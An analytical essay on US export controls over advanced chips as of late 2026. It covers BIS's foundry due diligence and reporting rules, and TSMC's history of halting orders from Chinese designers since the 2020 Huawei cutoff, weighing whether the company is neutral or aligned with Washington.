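The new restriction can apply to an American company's design office in Singapore because of the designer's location, even if the parent company is in California. If the parent is approved, much depends on whether its approval also covers the Singapore office, as the Semiconductor Industry Association had requested. The office may not need a licence anyway, because BIS exempted shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five added countries if the shipper files reports.

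The outlook for Chinese applicants is poor. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied a presumption of denial to exports of controlled chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even when the company is outside China. BIS reviews some chips bound for China case by case, but it designed that policy for genuine AI chips. It might quickly grant a license for a phone processor, since the application would show that the chip was far below the thresholds. Foundries have not had time to find out whether it would, and TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments while they apply.

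### Why BIS closed these options

One account describes the purpose as stopping Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from dividing AI chips into parts with fewer transistors than the limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The transistor count already covers one form of this, because it includes every advanced logic die in a package. It doesn't cover a designer who orders many small accelerators in separate packages and connects them on a circuit board. Based on the arithmetic for the H200, such chips could be quite powerful, so BIS was probably closing a real gap.

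But if the transistor count lets accelerators through, it does so wherever the designer is based, because a chip with 25 billion transistors performs the same whether it was designed in Singapore or Munich. BIS could have lowered the limit for everyone or required a performance test in doubtful cases. Instead, it kept the count only for designers in some countries.

BIS said in 2025 that it distrusted Chinese companies because it feared they would be pressured to lie to the foundry. That doesn't explain this choice, because the foundry's transistor count doesn't depend on what the designer says. TSMC knows the die's area and the density of its process, and when it does the packaging it can see what else goes into the package. Outside packaging houses are easier to mislead with a false plan, so this fear better justifies closing that option.

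In November 2026 BIS gave a different reason. It wanted "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere. A licence requirement lets BIS decide on each of these orders, even when nobody doubts the chip's specifications. This policy is coherent if the concern is Chinese companies' access to advanced manufacturing itself. But it is much broader than keeping powerful AI chips out of Chinese hands, because it also covers chips that would not otherwise need a licence.

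A defender of the rule could answer that location and ownership are useful evidence. Companies in the five added countries have been involved in suspected diversion, and it is better for BIS to examine a few hundred applications than to discover another Sophgo after it has received millions of dies. That argument is stronger for large orders of large chips than for phone processors. It would support setting a low transistor limit for designers in these countries and still letting the foundry clear chips below it without a licence, but BIS set no such limit.

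### Customers sorted by status and nationality

Clear rules can protect neutrality, as defenders of export controls argue, because they leave a foundry less room to act on private suspicion. The original presumption did this rather well. A TSMC employee who multiplies die area by transistor density doesn't have to decide whether a start-up's founder seems evasive, and usually doesn't have to read the design. Two customers who use the same process, die size and packaging get the same answer.

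The rule never treated all customers alike. Apple's M3 Pro laptop processor has 37 billion transistors, and Apple can clear a chip of that size with a data sheet because it is an approved designer. A new company with an identical chip would exceed the transistor limit and, unless it were approved or authorized, would need a licence wherever one applied. The newcomer gets worse service for the same product, though this is because of BIS's list and not because the foundry favours Apple.

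The rule also gives some customers a reason to buy more from the foundry. A designer with no special status can avoid getting an attestation from another company by having the foundry do its packaging. Small designers are the most likely to need this, and they were reportedly the main users of the transistor-count options. TSMC can sell packaging to its customers without breaking its promise not to compete with them, but it does compete with packaging houses, and the rule gives it an advantage over them.

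Until November 2026, the transistor count was the part of the system that applied regardless of the designer's nationality. A foundry that packaged the chip itself had to do so outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, but a company in Beijing with an ordinary phone chip could pass the same test as one in Munich. This equal treatment was valuable to a foundry that wanted to serve customers from every country as far as the law allowed.

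The November rule removes that common test for the affected designers. It goes by the nationality of companies, not people. A chip company founded in Texas by a Chinese citizen is treated as American if it has no Chinese parent, while one founded in Singapore by an American is not, unless it has a US parent. The foundry doesn't choose these criteria, and it has less discretion to abuse than when it must interpret a red flag. But it can no longer tell a Chinese customer that the outcome depends on the chip.

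The foundry also needs more than the details of the die and package it used to apply the transistor count. It must first find out where the designer is located and who ultimately owns it, and a mistake about a holding company can turn a lawful shipment into a violation. A start-up in Singapore that wants BIS to accept that its chip is for phones must disclose its ownership and planned products to the US government and agree to inspections, while its competitor in Munich can still rely on TSMC's calculation of the transistor count.

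## Reporting on customers to governments

A foundry gives governments information about its customers, who have less control over what it says than a start-up has over its own application for BIS approval. The foundry may provide this information in a routine report, in a licence application, in response to an investigation, or voluntarily.

| Route | Who reads it | What protects it | Whether the customer knows |
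|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | BIS | US export control confidentiality law | Yes, because it agrees beforehand |
| Licence application | BIS and usually the Departments of Defense, State and Energy | The same law | Almost always, because it supplies the details |
| Answer to an investigation | BIS agents, sometimes prosecutors and courts | The same law, until the information becomes evidence in open court | Often not until much later |
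| Voluntary disclosure | Whichever agency the foundry tells | The same law if it concerns an export violation, otherwise general rules on trade secrets | Only if the foundry chooses or has promised to tell it |

A licence application usually reveals the most about an order. It names the parties and describes the chip, quantity, value and end use. Under the November 2026 rule, more customers' orders need one. The due diligence rule used to let TSMC clear a Beijing company's phone chip without reporting the order to BIS. That chip now needs an application, which several US departments may read.

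The other two routes are sometimes meant to keep a disclosure secret from the customer. Investigators who suspect a front company don't want its supplier to warn it. TSMC made this sort of disclosure in October 2024, when it notified the US and Taiwanese authorities about Sophgo's chips, and few honest customers would object to it. They have more reason to care about routine reports, which cover companies that nobody suspects.

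### The quarterly report

The January 2025 rule requires foundries to report every quarter on chips they make for authorized designers, the companies from Taiwan and mostly allied countries that BIS trusts without having vetted. BIS specifies what each report must contain:

- the designer's name, address and point of contact;
- the foundry's own name and address;
- the 21-question vetting form; and
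- for each category of chip, its designer, its product names, the model number if known, and the quantity sold that quarter.

The reporting periods end in January, April, July and October, and the foundry has 30 days to email its report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification* shows that the report's fields were the same in March 2026. In November BIS amended that part of its regulations again. Its exemption for American-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries also depends on reports, so foundries may have to report on some American customers too.

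The rule doesn't specify who fills in the vetting form. Its wording suggests that the foundry does, because the questions are about "the entity" and include whether it has refused to answer questions or is paying too much, which a designer could hardly be expected to report about itself. But the designer must agree to give the foundry the information it needs, so in practice the two probably fill in the form together.

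It is also unclear which chips the foundry must report. The duty applies to chips that are "specified or presumed to be specified" under 3A090.a, but the quantity field mentions only chips "classified" there. Suppose a German designer's data sheet shows that its car chip is far below the thresholds. On a narrow reading, the foundry has nothing to report because the data sheet overcomes the presumption. On a broad reading, the foundry must report the chip because it was initially presumed to be controlled. BIS's explanation favours the broad reading, since it describes the reports as a condition of letting these designers clear their own chips. If the reports covered only real AI chips, BIS would learn nothing about cases in which a designer had wrongly declared that its chip fell outside 3A090.a.

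The choice of customers is also odd. BIS said it wanted better reporting on newer customers who might pose a higher risk of diversion, but a Chinese company can't be an authorized designer, so Sophgo could never have appeared in one of these reports. Approved designers such as Nvidia and Apple are exempt. The reports therefore cover authorized designers, which BIS considers safe enough to believe but hasn't examined. Most approved designers are American, so the exemption mostly benefits American companies.

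### What stays at the foundry

The required fields of the quarterly report include no design data. BIS doesn't ask for the layout file, the transistor count, the chip's performance or the data sheet the designer gave the foundry. It also doesn't ask for the price or the designer's own customers. BIS seems to have expected short documents, because it estimated that the rule's new reports and requests would add 1,704 submissions a year and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes each.

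Some of the required information is still commercially sensitive. If a start-up's quarterly quantities go from 300 chips to 500 and then to 40,000, anyone who sees the reports knows that it has found a large buyer, perhaps before it has announced the product. The vetting form has yes-or-no questions, but if an order looks too large for the customer, the foundry must also explain why it went ahead, which may mean disclosing that a particular cloud company has ordered the chips. The foundry must keep the form in its records.

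BIS also gets technical information from the designer's own application for approved status, which the designer must promptly update after any material change. From 2027, authorized status will depend on having applied for approval, so a company that wants to keep that status will have to tell BIS directly about its future products. This discloses much more than the foundry's report on chips it has already sold.

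### The 2021 request for chip data

Foundries had already faced a broader request for information during the chip shortage, when carmakers were stopping production lines for lack of parts. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department published a notice asking companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The questionnaire asked chipmakers about their manufacturing processes, sales, inventories, order backlogs and delivery times. It also asked them to list the top three customers for each product and each customer's share of sales.

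Answering the Commerce Department's questions was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that the government had other tools if companies didn't cooperate. The department wanted to find out where the bottlenecks were and whether some buyers were hoarding chips. A foundry's customer list would have helped, but foundries had promised to keep such lists secret.

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said publicly that the company would not give away sensitive information, especially about customers. Taiwan's government supported the company, and the economy ministry offered to help Taiwanese companies that received unreasonable demands. South Korea's government raised its own concerns with Washington on behalf of Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese state media called the request coercive and warned that the United States could use the answers against Chinese companies. Among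 customers, carmakers wanted more openness because they couldn't find out where their chips were, while the big chip designers mostly stayed out of the public argument.

TSMC answered by the deadline with one public document and two confidential ones, and said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix also reportedly left out customers' names, and South Korean press reports said the department had agreed to accept figures grouped by industry. Outsiders can't check the confidential files, so the main evidence that TSMC named no customers is its own statement. But a false statement would have been risky, because dozens of US officials could have contradicted it.

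The department did not carry out its threat. In January 2022 it announced that it had received more than 150 responses, and it published useful findings from them that did not depend on knowing who TSMC's customers were. Buyers' typical inventories of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and the worst shortages were in older kinds of chip.

So a foundry can satisfy a government without naming customers if the government wants to understand a market. But the due diligence rule is meant to help BIS find the one designer whose orders don't make sense, and a total for the whole car industry or all phone makers would hide that designer. The 2021 request was also negotiable because it had no legal force, whereas a foundry that left a customer's name out of a quarterly report would be breaking the due diligence rule.

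### A government with chip companies of its own

The Chinese warnings in 2021 were self-interested, but companies in friendly countries have a similar worry. The US government promotes the American chip industry as well as policing exports. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, administers the subsidies for chip factories that Congress created in 2022. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paid for with grants it had already promised. Intel's processors compete with those of TSMC's customers, and its foundry business competes with TSMC.

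FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up, designs AI chips for data centres, has TSMC make them and competes with Nvidia. No South Korean company was on BIS's original list of approved designers. If FuriosaAI were an authorized designer, TSMC would tell the US government every quarter how many chips FuriosaAI had bought, while nobody would file the same report about Nvidia.

The simplest fear is that an official will pass such figures to an American rival. No public case shows BIS doing this with a foundry's reports. European companies have an older reason for suspicion. In 2000, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged that the United States had spied on some of them. He said the spying was meant to catch bribery and denied that the government gave their technology to American competitors. A chip designer in Munich may believe him and still prefer not to depend on the restraint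 of American officials who don't answer to European voters.

A more realistic fear is that the government will use the information itself. An official who knows that a foreign chip is selling well can, without leaking anything, take that into account when setting subsidies, tariffs or the next performance threshold. The United States already considers access to foundries in some export decisions. In its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to prevent exports from reducing "global foundry capacity" in ways that would harm national security. This is a legitimate concern for a government, but it is close to a concern about whether American customers can get enough wafers, which foundries' reports on their other customers would help officials judge.

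### What protects a Korean or European designer

US law gives the information fairly strong protection against publication. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold information it obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements and enforcement. It also exempts this information from freedom-of-information requests, which a competitor could otherwise use to get it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Neither law covers only American companies, so a chip designer in Seoul has the same protection on paper as one in California.

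However, the commerce secretary can release the information if they decide this is in the national interest, and congressional committees can obtain it. The 2018 act also excludes BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a government agency in court, so a foreign designer would have difficulty stopping a release. An American company would have the same difficulty, but it could ask its senator for help. More importantly, although these laws protect well against leaks, they do little to stop officials from using what they know to make industrial policy that favours American companies.

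Consent is a better answer than it first appears, because a designer becomes authorized only if it agrees to the reporting, and a German or South Korean company can sometimes do without that status. If the foundry can clear the company's chip by the transistor count, the quarterly reporting duty doesn't apply. The withdrawal of the worldwide licence requirement in November 2026 gives the company another way to do without authorized status, since a large chip that TSMC delivers in Germany or South Korea may now need no licence even if TSMC has to presume that it is controlled.

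A designer has less choice about reporting if its chips must pass through a restricted country. Malaysia, for example, has a large packaging industry, and a designer that sends large chips there for assembly may need approved or authorized status to avoid a licence application. The application would give the US government more information than the quarterly report does, so agreeing to the report is the less intrusive of the two options the government has set.

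The law of the designer's own country may also limit what a foundry can report. South Korea restricts exports of what it calls national core technology, which includes some semiconductor technology. A name and a quantity are unlikely to count, but the detailed specifications in an application for approved status might. A clause in a contract with TSMC couldn't override Korean law. In the European Union, the 2016 directive on trade secrets permits disclosures that EU or national law requires, but this exception doesn't cover disclosures required only by a US export rule. A foundry reporting on a European designer therefore has good reason to get the designer's written consent.

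Washington can also pressure the designer's government. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Reports about a country's chip designers could become evidence in a dispute with the country itself, which no individual company can consent to or prevent.

Aggregation would protect designers from leaks and favouritism, because officials would never receive an individual company's figures. It works best where there are many companies. South Korea has only a handful of AI chip designers, and a total for two of them would let each work out the other's purchases. If TSMC reported that it had made 50,000 accelerators for the pair, a designer that had bought 30,000 would know that its rival had bought 20,000. BIS could ask for ranges instead of exact quantities, which would hide small changes in a designer's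 business but still show that a company with ten employees had ordered tens of thousands of chips. BIS would still need the company's name to investigate.

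## TSMC's political neutrality since the 2020 Huawei cutoff

A refused order hurts a foreign chip designer immediately, while a report to a government may hurt it later if an official acts on it. In 2020 TSMC refused Huawei's orders because the US government had named Huawei. By November 2026 TSMC was reportedly withholding ordinary phone chips because of where their designers were headquartered. Its reasons for turning away Chinese customers had changed several times by then, and now covered many companies that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

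### Huawei in 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could have dropped Huawei to please Washington, but it legally kept supplying the company for more than a year. At the time, a listing affected a foreign-made chip mainly if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and TSMC calculated that its chips for Huawei stayed below that.

BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's designs with equipment derived from US technology. Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in July that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship nothing after the deadline. In August BIS widened the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei couldn't buy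 ready-made processors from a firm such as MediaTek, another TSMC customer.

TSMC complied with the law and kept supplying Huawei for as long as it allowed. The rule required a licence for sales rather than banning them outright, and the American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm both obtained licences to sell Huawei some products later that year. It isn't known how hard TSMC tried to get a licence for Huawei's simpler chips.

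Huawei's 13 per cent of TSMC's sales came to roughly $4.5 billion a year, on Barrett's figures. That was as much revenue as about 75 average customers brought in, though Liu's remark that TSMC had 499 other customers made the loss sound like one in five hundred. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 to 6 per cent in the fourth. Investors seemed hardly to mind the loss of Huawei, as Barrett noted that TSMC's shares rose almost 50 per cent between May and late July, helped by a setback at Intel.

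### Phytium and Russia

The next named case is harder to explain by the law alone. In April 2021 BIS put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, including the processor designer Phytium. The South China Morning Post reported within days that TSMC had stopped taking new orders for Phytium's chips.

If so, TSMC probably did more than it had to. The broad rule that BIS had written for Huawei applied only to companies whose Entity List entries carried the same footnote as Huawei's, and Phytium's didn't. An ordinary listing didn't restrict most foreign-made chips. BIS didn't add a footnote with a similar effect to Phytium's entry until October 2022, a year and a half later.

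TSMC had reason to expect a legal duty to cut off Phytium. The Washington Post had just reported that Phytium's chips powered a computer used in China's research on hypersonic missiles, and the Huawei case had shown that BIS would rewrite a rule that let TSMC keep supplying a company on the Entity List. But acting on an expected duty is different from obeying an existing one. Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* describes TSMC as moving quickly to cut off Huawei and other blacklisted firms. TSMC may have cut off Phytium before the law required it to, though the evidence is a press report that TSMC never publicly confirmed.

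Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, The Washington Post reported that TSMC had suspended all sales to Russia, and to third parties known to supply Russia, while it worked through the new sanctions. The suspension was probably a little broader than the American rules, which covered listed categories of goods. Russian designers such as Baikal Electronics bought very few chips, and because Taiwan's government had joined the sanctions, TSMC faced no conflict between its home country and the United States. Still, TSMC had now refused customers because of their country, more than four years before BIS made a designer's nationality decisive for ordinary Chinese chips.

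### Biren and the performance rules

In October 2022 BIS began controlling AI chips based on their performance. The rule covered any chip that reached 4800 on a measure much like total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A foundry needed a licence to make such a chip for any Chinese company, even one that was not on any list.

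Biren, a start-up in Shanghai, had announced such a chip two months earlier. It advertised the BR100, made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

1,024 × 16 = 16,384.

That was more than three times the threshold, and the chip's advertised link speed was 640 gigabytes per second. Bloomberg reported later in October that TSMC had suspended production for Biren, although it hadn't yet concluded whether the chips were covered. According to the Financial Times, Biren then lowered the advertised link speed to 576 gigabytes per second. This put the chip below the second threshold without changing its computing power.

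The law required TSMC to refuse chips above both thresholds, but not to stop work on chips below them. TSMC went further than the rule required by pausing work on Biren's chip until it knew whether the chip exceeded both. It would be odd to blame TSMC for this, since guessing wrong would have been a violation. TSMC also did not pause the work because Biren was Chinese as such. Chinese designers with weaker chips could still place orders, and many did.

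In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the definition, added performance density and put Biren itself on the Entity List. Biren had changed its specifications to comply with the earlier rule, but no change to its product could lift the Entity List restrictions. Defenders of impartial rules rely on published thresholds so that designers know which chips are allowed, but the threshold Biren had designed around lasted only about a year.

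The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. The law therefore already depended on the buyer's nationality, but only for chips powerful enough to be controlled.

### The halt of November 2024

Three weeks after press reports linked TSMC's chips to Huawei's processors in the Sophgo case, the Financial Times reported that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would stop making their AI chips at 7 nanometres and below. Reuters then reported that the Commerce Department had ordered the halt in a letter. Until then, the halt had looked like TSMC's own decision, perhaps to protect itself before Donald Trump returned to office.

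US rules let BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing anything. That makes it hard to judge TSMC's conduct. The halt seems to have been what the letter required, but only TSMC and the government know the exact wording, so a customer who lost an order couldn't check whether TSMC had interpreted it broadly.

The reason for the refusals had also changed. These designers lost their orders because another Chinese customer, Sophgo, was suspected of deceiving TSMC. BIS hadn't accused them of anything, and some of their chips may well have been under the performance thresholds. Even a designer that could prove its chip was under the thresholds had no way to prove that it wouldn't deceive TSMC.

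This business continued after the halt. The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 gave Chinese designers a way to clear chips by transistor count. In May 2025 Xiaomi launched a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, made on a 3-nanometre process that only TSMC could plausibly have supplied. If some Chinese AI chip designers kept their 7-nanometre access until November 2026, as The Straits Times reported, TSMC either resumed some of the AI work it had stopped in 2024 or never stopped all of it. TSMC had an excuse to drop its Chinese customers and seems not to have used it.

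### The halts of November 2026

BIS filed its new rule on Monday 16 November 2026, and it was in force that Thursday. By then TSMC and Samsung had begun to stop shipments.

The fullest account of TSMC's instructions comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried. TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below until US licences arrive. Designers who can't get a licence may generally use the 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Staff must look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, who will package its chips and how they will be shipped. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. TSMC told Reuters that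 it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and that it doesn't comment on market rumours.

The 28-nanometre process, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2011, is a poor substitute for most customers. Moving a modern phone processor to it would make the chip several times larger and use much more power, so offering a phone company this process amounts to a refusal.

Park (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that named Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as Samsung customers in China. Samsung had not stopped all chip shipments to these companies, and the newspaper could not confirm how much it had stopped. An industry source thought the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for licenses could considerably disrupt production.

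The central part of TSMC's response was simply compliance with the export rules. A transistor count was no longer enough to clear these chips, so TSMC and Samsung had to stop unless they had a licence. Other parts of TSMC's response go, or appear to go, beyond what the rules required.

The conditions on older processes are the clearest example. The presumption doesn't apply to 28- or 40-nanometre chips, which have planar transistors. TSMC still has a technical reason for its conditions. Google's first AI accelerator, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units running at 0.7 gigahertz, which comes to about 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a TPP of about 734. Its die was no larger than about 331 square millimetres. A die of the same design at the maximum printable size, 858 square millimetres, would have a TPP of

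734 × 858 / 331 ≈ 1,900.

One such die falls well short of 4,800, but three in a package reach about 5,700. A chip that meets the definition is controlled whatever process it is made on. TSMC's ban on advanced packaging rules out the most likely way for a 28-nanometre product to meet that definition, but it also excludes some harmless chips that TSMC could legally make.

TSMC is required to ask about shareholders. BIS states in its summary of the November rule that foundries must investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A minority Chinese shareholder doesn't make a company Chinese under the new rule, however, and the separate US rule on firms half-owned by listed companies remains suspended. TSMC would exceed the law only if it turned away, say, a Californian start-up because a Chinese fund owned a tenth of it, and nobody has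 reported such a case.

TSMC may also have stopped some orders that the rule permits. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed compliance. The hold may have been necessary for any non-Chinese firms in Singapore or another newly restricted country, but for any others it was a precaution. Three days is very little time to trace the ownership of hundreds of customers, and Morrison Foerster noted that parts of the rule had not been widely expected. This makes a hold of a week or two easy to excuse, but not one that lasted into the spring.

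There is no public sign that TSMC did less than the rule required.

Samsung and TSMC stopped shipments in the same week, although their interests differ a good deal. Samsung is a South Korean company with its own relations with Beijing, and it makes phones that compete with those of some Chinese chip customers. The rule explains the shared timing much better than any political preference specific to TSMC.

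### What Chinese customers are worth to TSMC

TSMC classifies revenue by the country where the customer is headquartered. The shares below come from its annual results, and the dollar amounts are those shares multiplied by total revenue.

| Year | Chinese customers' share of revenue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20% | $7 billion |
| 2020 | 17% | $8 billion |
| 2021 | 10% | $6 billion |
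| 2022 | 11% | $8 billion |
| 2023 | 12% | $8 billion |
| 2024 | 11% | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 8–9% | $10 billion |

TSMC won't report a full-year figure for 2026 until early 2027, and that figure will include only six weeks of the new rule.

In dollar terms, TSMC sold more to Chinese customers in 2025 than in 2019, when Huawei was still buying, even though China's share of its revenue fell by more than half. The share fell mainly because American companies, especially Nvidia, bought so much more. After losing Huawei in 2020, TSMC rebuilt its Chinese business during four years of tightening controls.

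A customer's headquarters is an imperfect guide to where its chips go. TSMC's sales to Nvidia count as North American even if Nvidia later sells the chips in China. Sophgo's orders, worth an estimated $500 million, counted as Chinese and made up nearly 3 per cent of TSMC's Chinese revenue for 2023 and 2024. TSMC doesn't publish how much of its Chinese revenue comes from chips made at 16 nanometres and below, so outsiders can't work out how much revenue the November halts put at risk.

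The figures show that complying with US demands has cost TSMC little. The Global Taiwan Institute pointed out that TSMC has avoided financial damage because demand for its services far exceeds supply. Throughout this period, TSMC had other buyers for its wafers. A foundry with idle plants might have fought harder to keep its Chinese customers, or looked less closely at them.

### Taiwan's own controls

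Taiwan's government has a stronger claim on TSMC than Washington does. Its National Development Fund owns about 6 per cent of the company and has a seat on the board. Taiwanese law requires exporters to get permits for strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers.

Taiwan has also used chips in a dispute that did not involve the United States. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria, but suspended the limits within days. The amounts were tiny, but a South African customer could reasonably have concluded that buying from Taiwan carries its own political risk.

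Taiwan was much slower than the United States to restrict AI chip exports. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that, as late as June 2026, Taiwan didn't treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort about restricting the industry, which had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

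That changed in October 2026, when Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, confirmed that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export control list, but gave no starting date. Sending them to China without permission would then be a criminal offence, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. People familiar with the plan said the restrictions might extend beyond blacklisted companies such as Huawei and SMIC to all customers in China, according to Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026).

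The plan is aimed mainly at people who smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips out of Taiwan. TSMC doesn't sell servers, but it does ship advanced chips, so the plan could also apply to it. The fine would be trivial for a company of its size, but a manager who approved an illegal shipment could face prison.

A Taiwanese law would also change the argument about neutrality. TSMC would be refusing Chinese orders to comply with its own country's law, as companies everywhere do, rather than only to follow the rules of a foreign government that has power over its equipment. Kung weakened this defence by saying that the measures would "correspond to American ones" and that Taiwan had made commitments in its trade agreement with the United States. A customer in Shenzhen may fairly ask whether the Taiwanese law is independent of the American one.

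### American money, tariffs and foundry capacity

TSMC announced its first large American plant, a $12 billion project in Arizona, hours before BIS issued the Huawei rule in May 2020. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore told Barrett that he saw the plant as "a concession" to gain leverage in Washington. If so, TSMC still lost Huawei as a customer. By March 2025 TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. It had also accepted up to $6.6 billion in US subsidies, on terms that restrict its expansion in China.

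C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the company built new plants to satisfy customers rather than foreign governments (Wu, 2022, *TSMC CEO warns of weakening trust among countries*). This is partly plausible, since Apple had said it would be the Arizona plant's largest customer and North American companies provide around three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. But it doesn't explain the timing or size of the later increases, which came while Trump was threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips.

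The US government can use tariffs to press Taiwan as a whole. Under the trade agreement of early 2026, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, partly in return for investment in American industry. Kung's plan for criminal penalties follows from the same agreement, so the tariff negotiation also affected which customers in China a Taiwanese company may lawfully supply.

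TSMC's plant in Nanjing gives Washington more direct leverage over the company. After the 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment, the plant needed US permission to receive American tools. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* described the company's authorisation as permanent but warned that the US government might still end it. BIS did so with effect from the end of 2025, and the plant now depends on a licence that TSMC must renew every year to keep getting tools and spare parts.

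The January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China concerns the order in which TSMC serves its customers. It allows case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies that the sale meets several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The sale must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips for use in the United States. It must not use global foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States, so a company that shipped 400,000 chips for use in the United States could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

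The rule binds the exporter, in practice Nvidia or AMD, and not TSMC. But Nvidia can't know from its own books whether its order for China displaces wafers that a smaller American designer wanted. Only TSMC knows that, and it has guarded its control over allocating capacity more carefully than any other decision since its early years. To help Nvidia honestly certify that its order doesn't displace American ones, TSMC would have to tell it something about other customers' orders or schedule American orders first. The rule offers no similar protection to a South Korean or German designer whose chips are for users at home. A foundry that applied the rule faithfully would still not refuse any customer, but it would give American demand priority.

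### Beijing's warnings

A Chinese "blocking statute" of January 2021 lets Chinese companies seek compensation for damage they suffer when a multinational complies with foreign laws, such as American export controls. Each of TSMC's refusals since then could in principle lead to such a claim. TSMC drew investors' attention to the statute in its 2024 report, but said that measures of this kind had not materially affected its results. No Chinese designer is publicly known to have sued TSMC, and those that hope to have more chips made there have little reason to.

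Beijing has mostly directed its public anger at the US government rather than TSMC. After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced it, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Both statements came days before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

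When Taiwan's plan for criminal penalties first leaked in June, Beijing blamed the island's governing party. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) quotes Chen Binhua, of the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, who predicted that such controls would make Taiwan's chip industry lose its advantages. In the same briefing he invited Taiwanese businesses to invest on the mainland.

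The Global Taiwan Institute observed in 2025 that Chinese retaliation usually skips Taiwanese firms, and suggested that any move against TSMC would signal a change. China's restraint doesn't prove that it regards TSMC as neutral, since it may have other reasons to spare the company. TSMC makes chips that Chinese companies can't get at home, so punishing it would hurt Chinese customers first. It also employs people in Nanjing and Shanghai, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory.

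### Obeying the law or taking a side

One reading of these six years is that TSMC is as neutral as it ever was. It sells to anybody the law allows, and the law has changed. Consistent with this, TSMC supplied Huawei for sixteen months after the first US listing, until the last permitted day. It also made a 3-nanometre processor for Xiaomi in 2025, when it could have cited the Sophgo affair as a reason to refuse. Wei criticised the controls in public, which a committed partner of the United States would have had no need to do. In December 2022, two months after Washington introduced its biggest chip controls, he said that export controls destroyed the productivity gained through globalisation, and that the "scariest thing" was the weakening of trust between countries.

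The other reading is that TSMC has joined the American side and describes this as compliance. When TSMC acts against a customer to obey a law, that law nearly always comes from Washington, or from Taipei at Washington's request. TSMC can't satisfy both China's blocking statute and the US export rules in the same transaction, and it has chosen the US rules each time. It has also promised to invest $165 billion in the United States, accepted limits on its growth in China and perhaps dropped Phytium before it had to. The Global Taiwan Institute concludes that Taiwan is handing over some control of its most prized company in the hope of American protection.

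Much of the evidence fits both neutrality and loyalty to the United States. A neutral company would comply with whichever government could shut it down, and the United States can do that by cutting off equipment and spare parts, while China can't. American customers also provide about nine times as much revenue as Chinese ones. TSMC would therefore behave roughly as it has even if nobody there cared which country won. "Neutral" may be too generous a word for a company that always gives way to the same government, but its conduct so far looks more like a response to pressure than loyalty. Phytium is the main exception, and the evidence for it is thin.

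The difference hardly matters today to a Beijing phone company whose processor is stuck in Taiwan, but it does affect what TSMC will do next, some of which will be visible within months.

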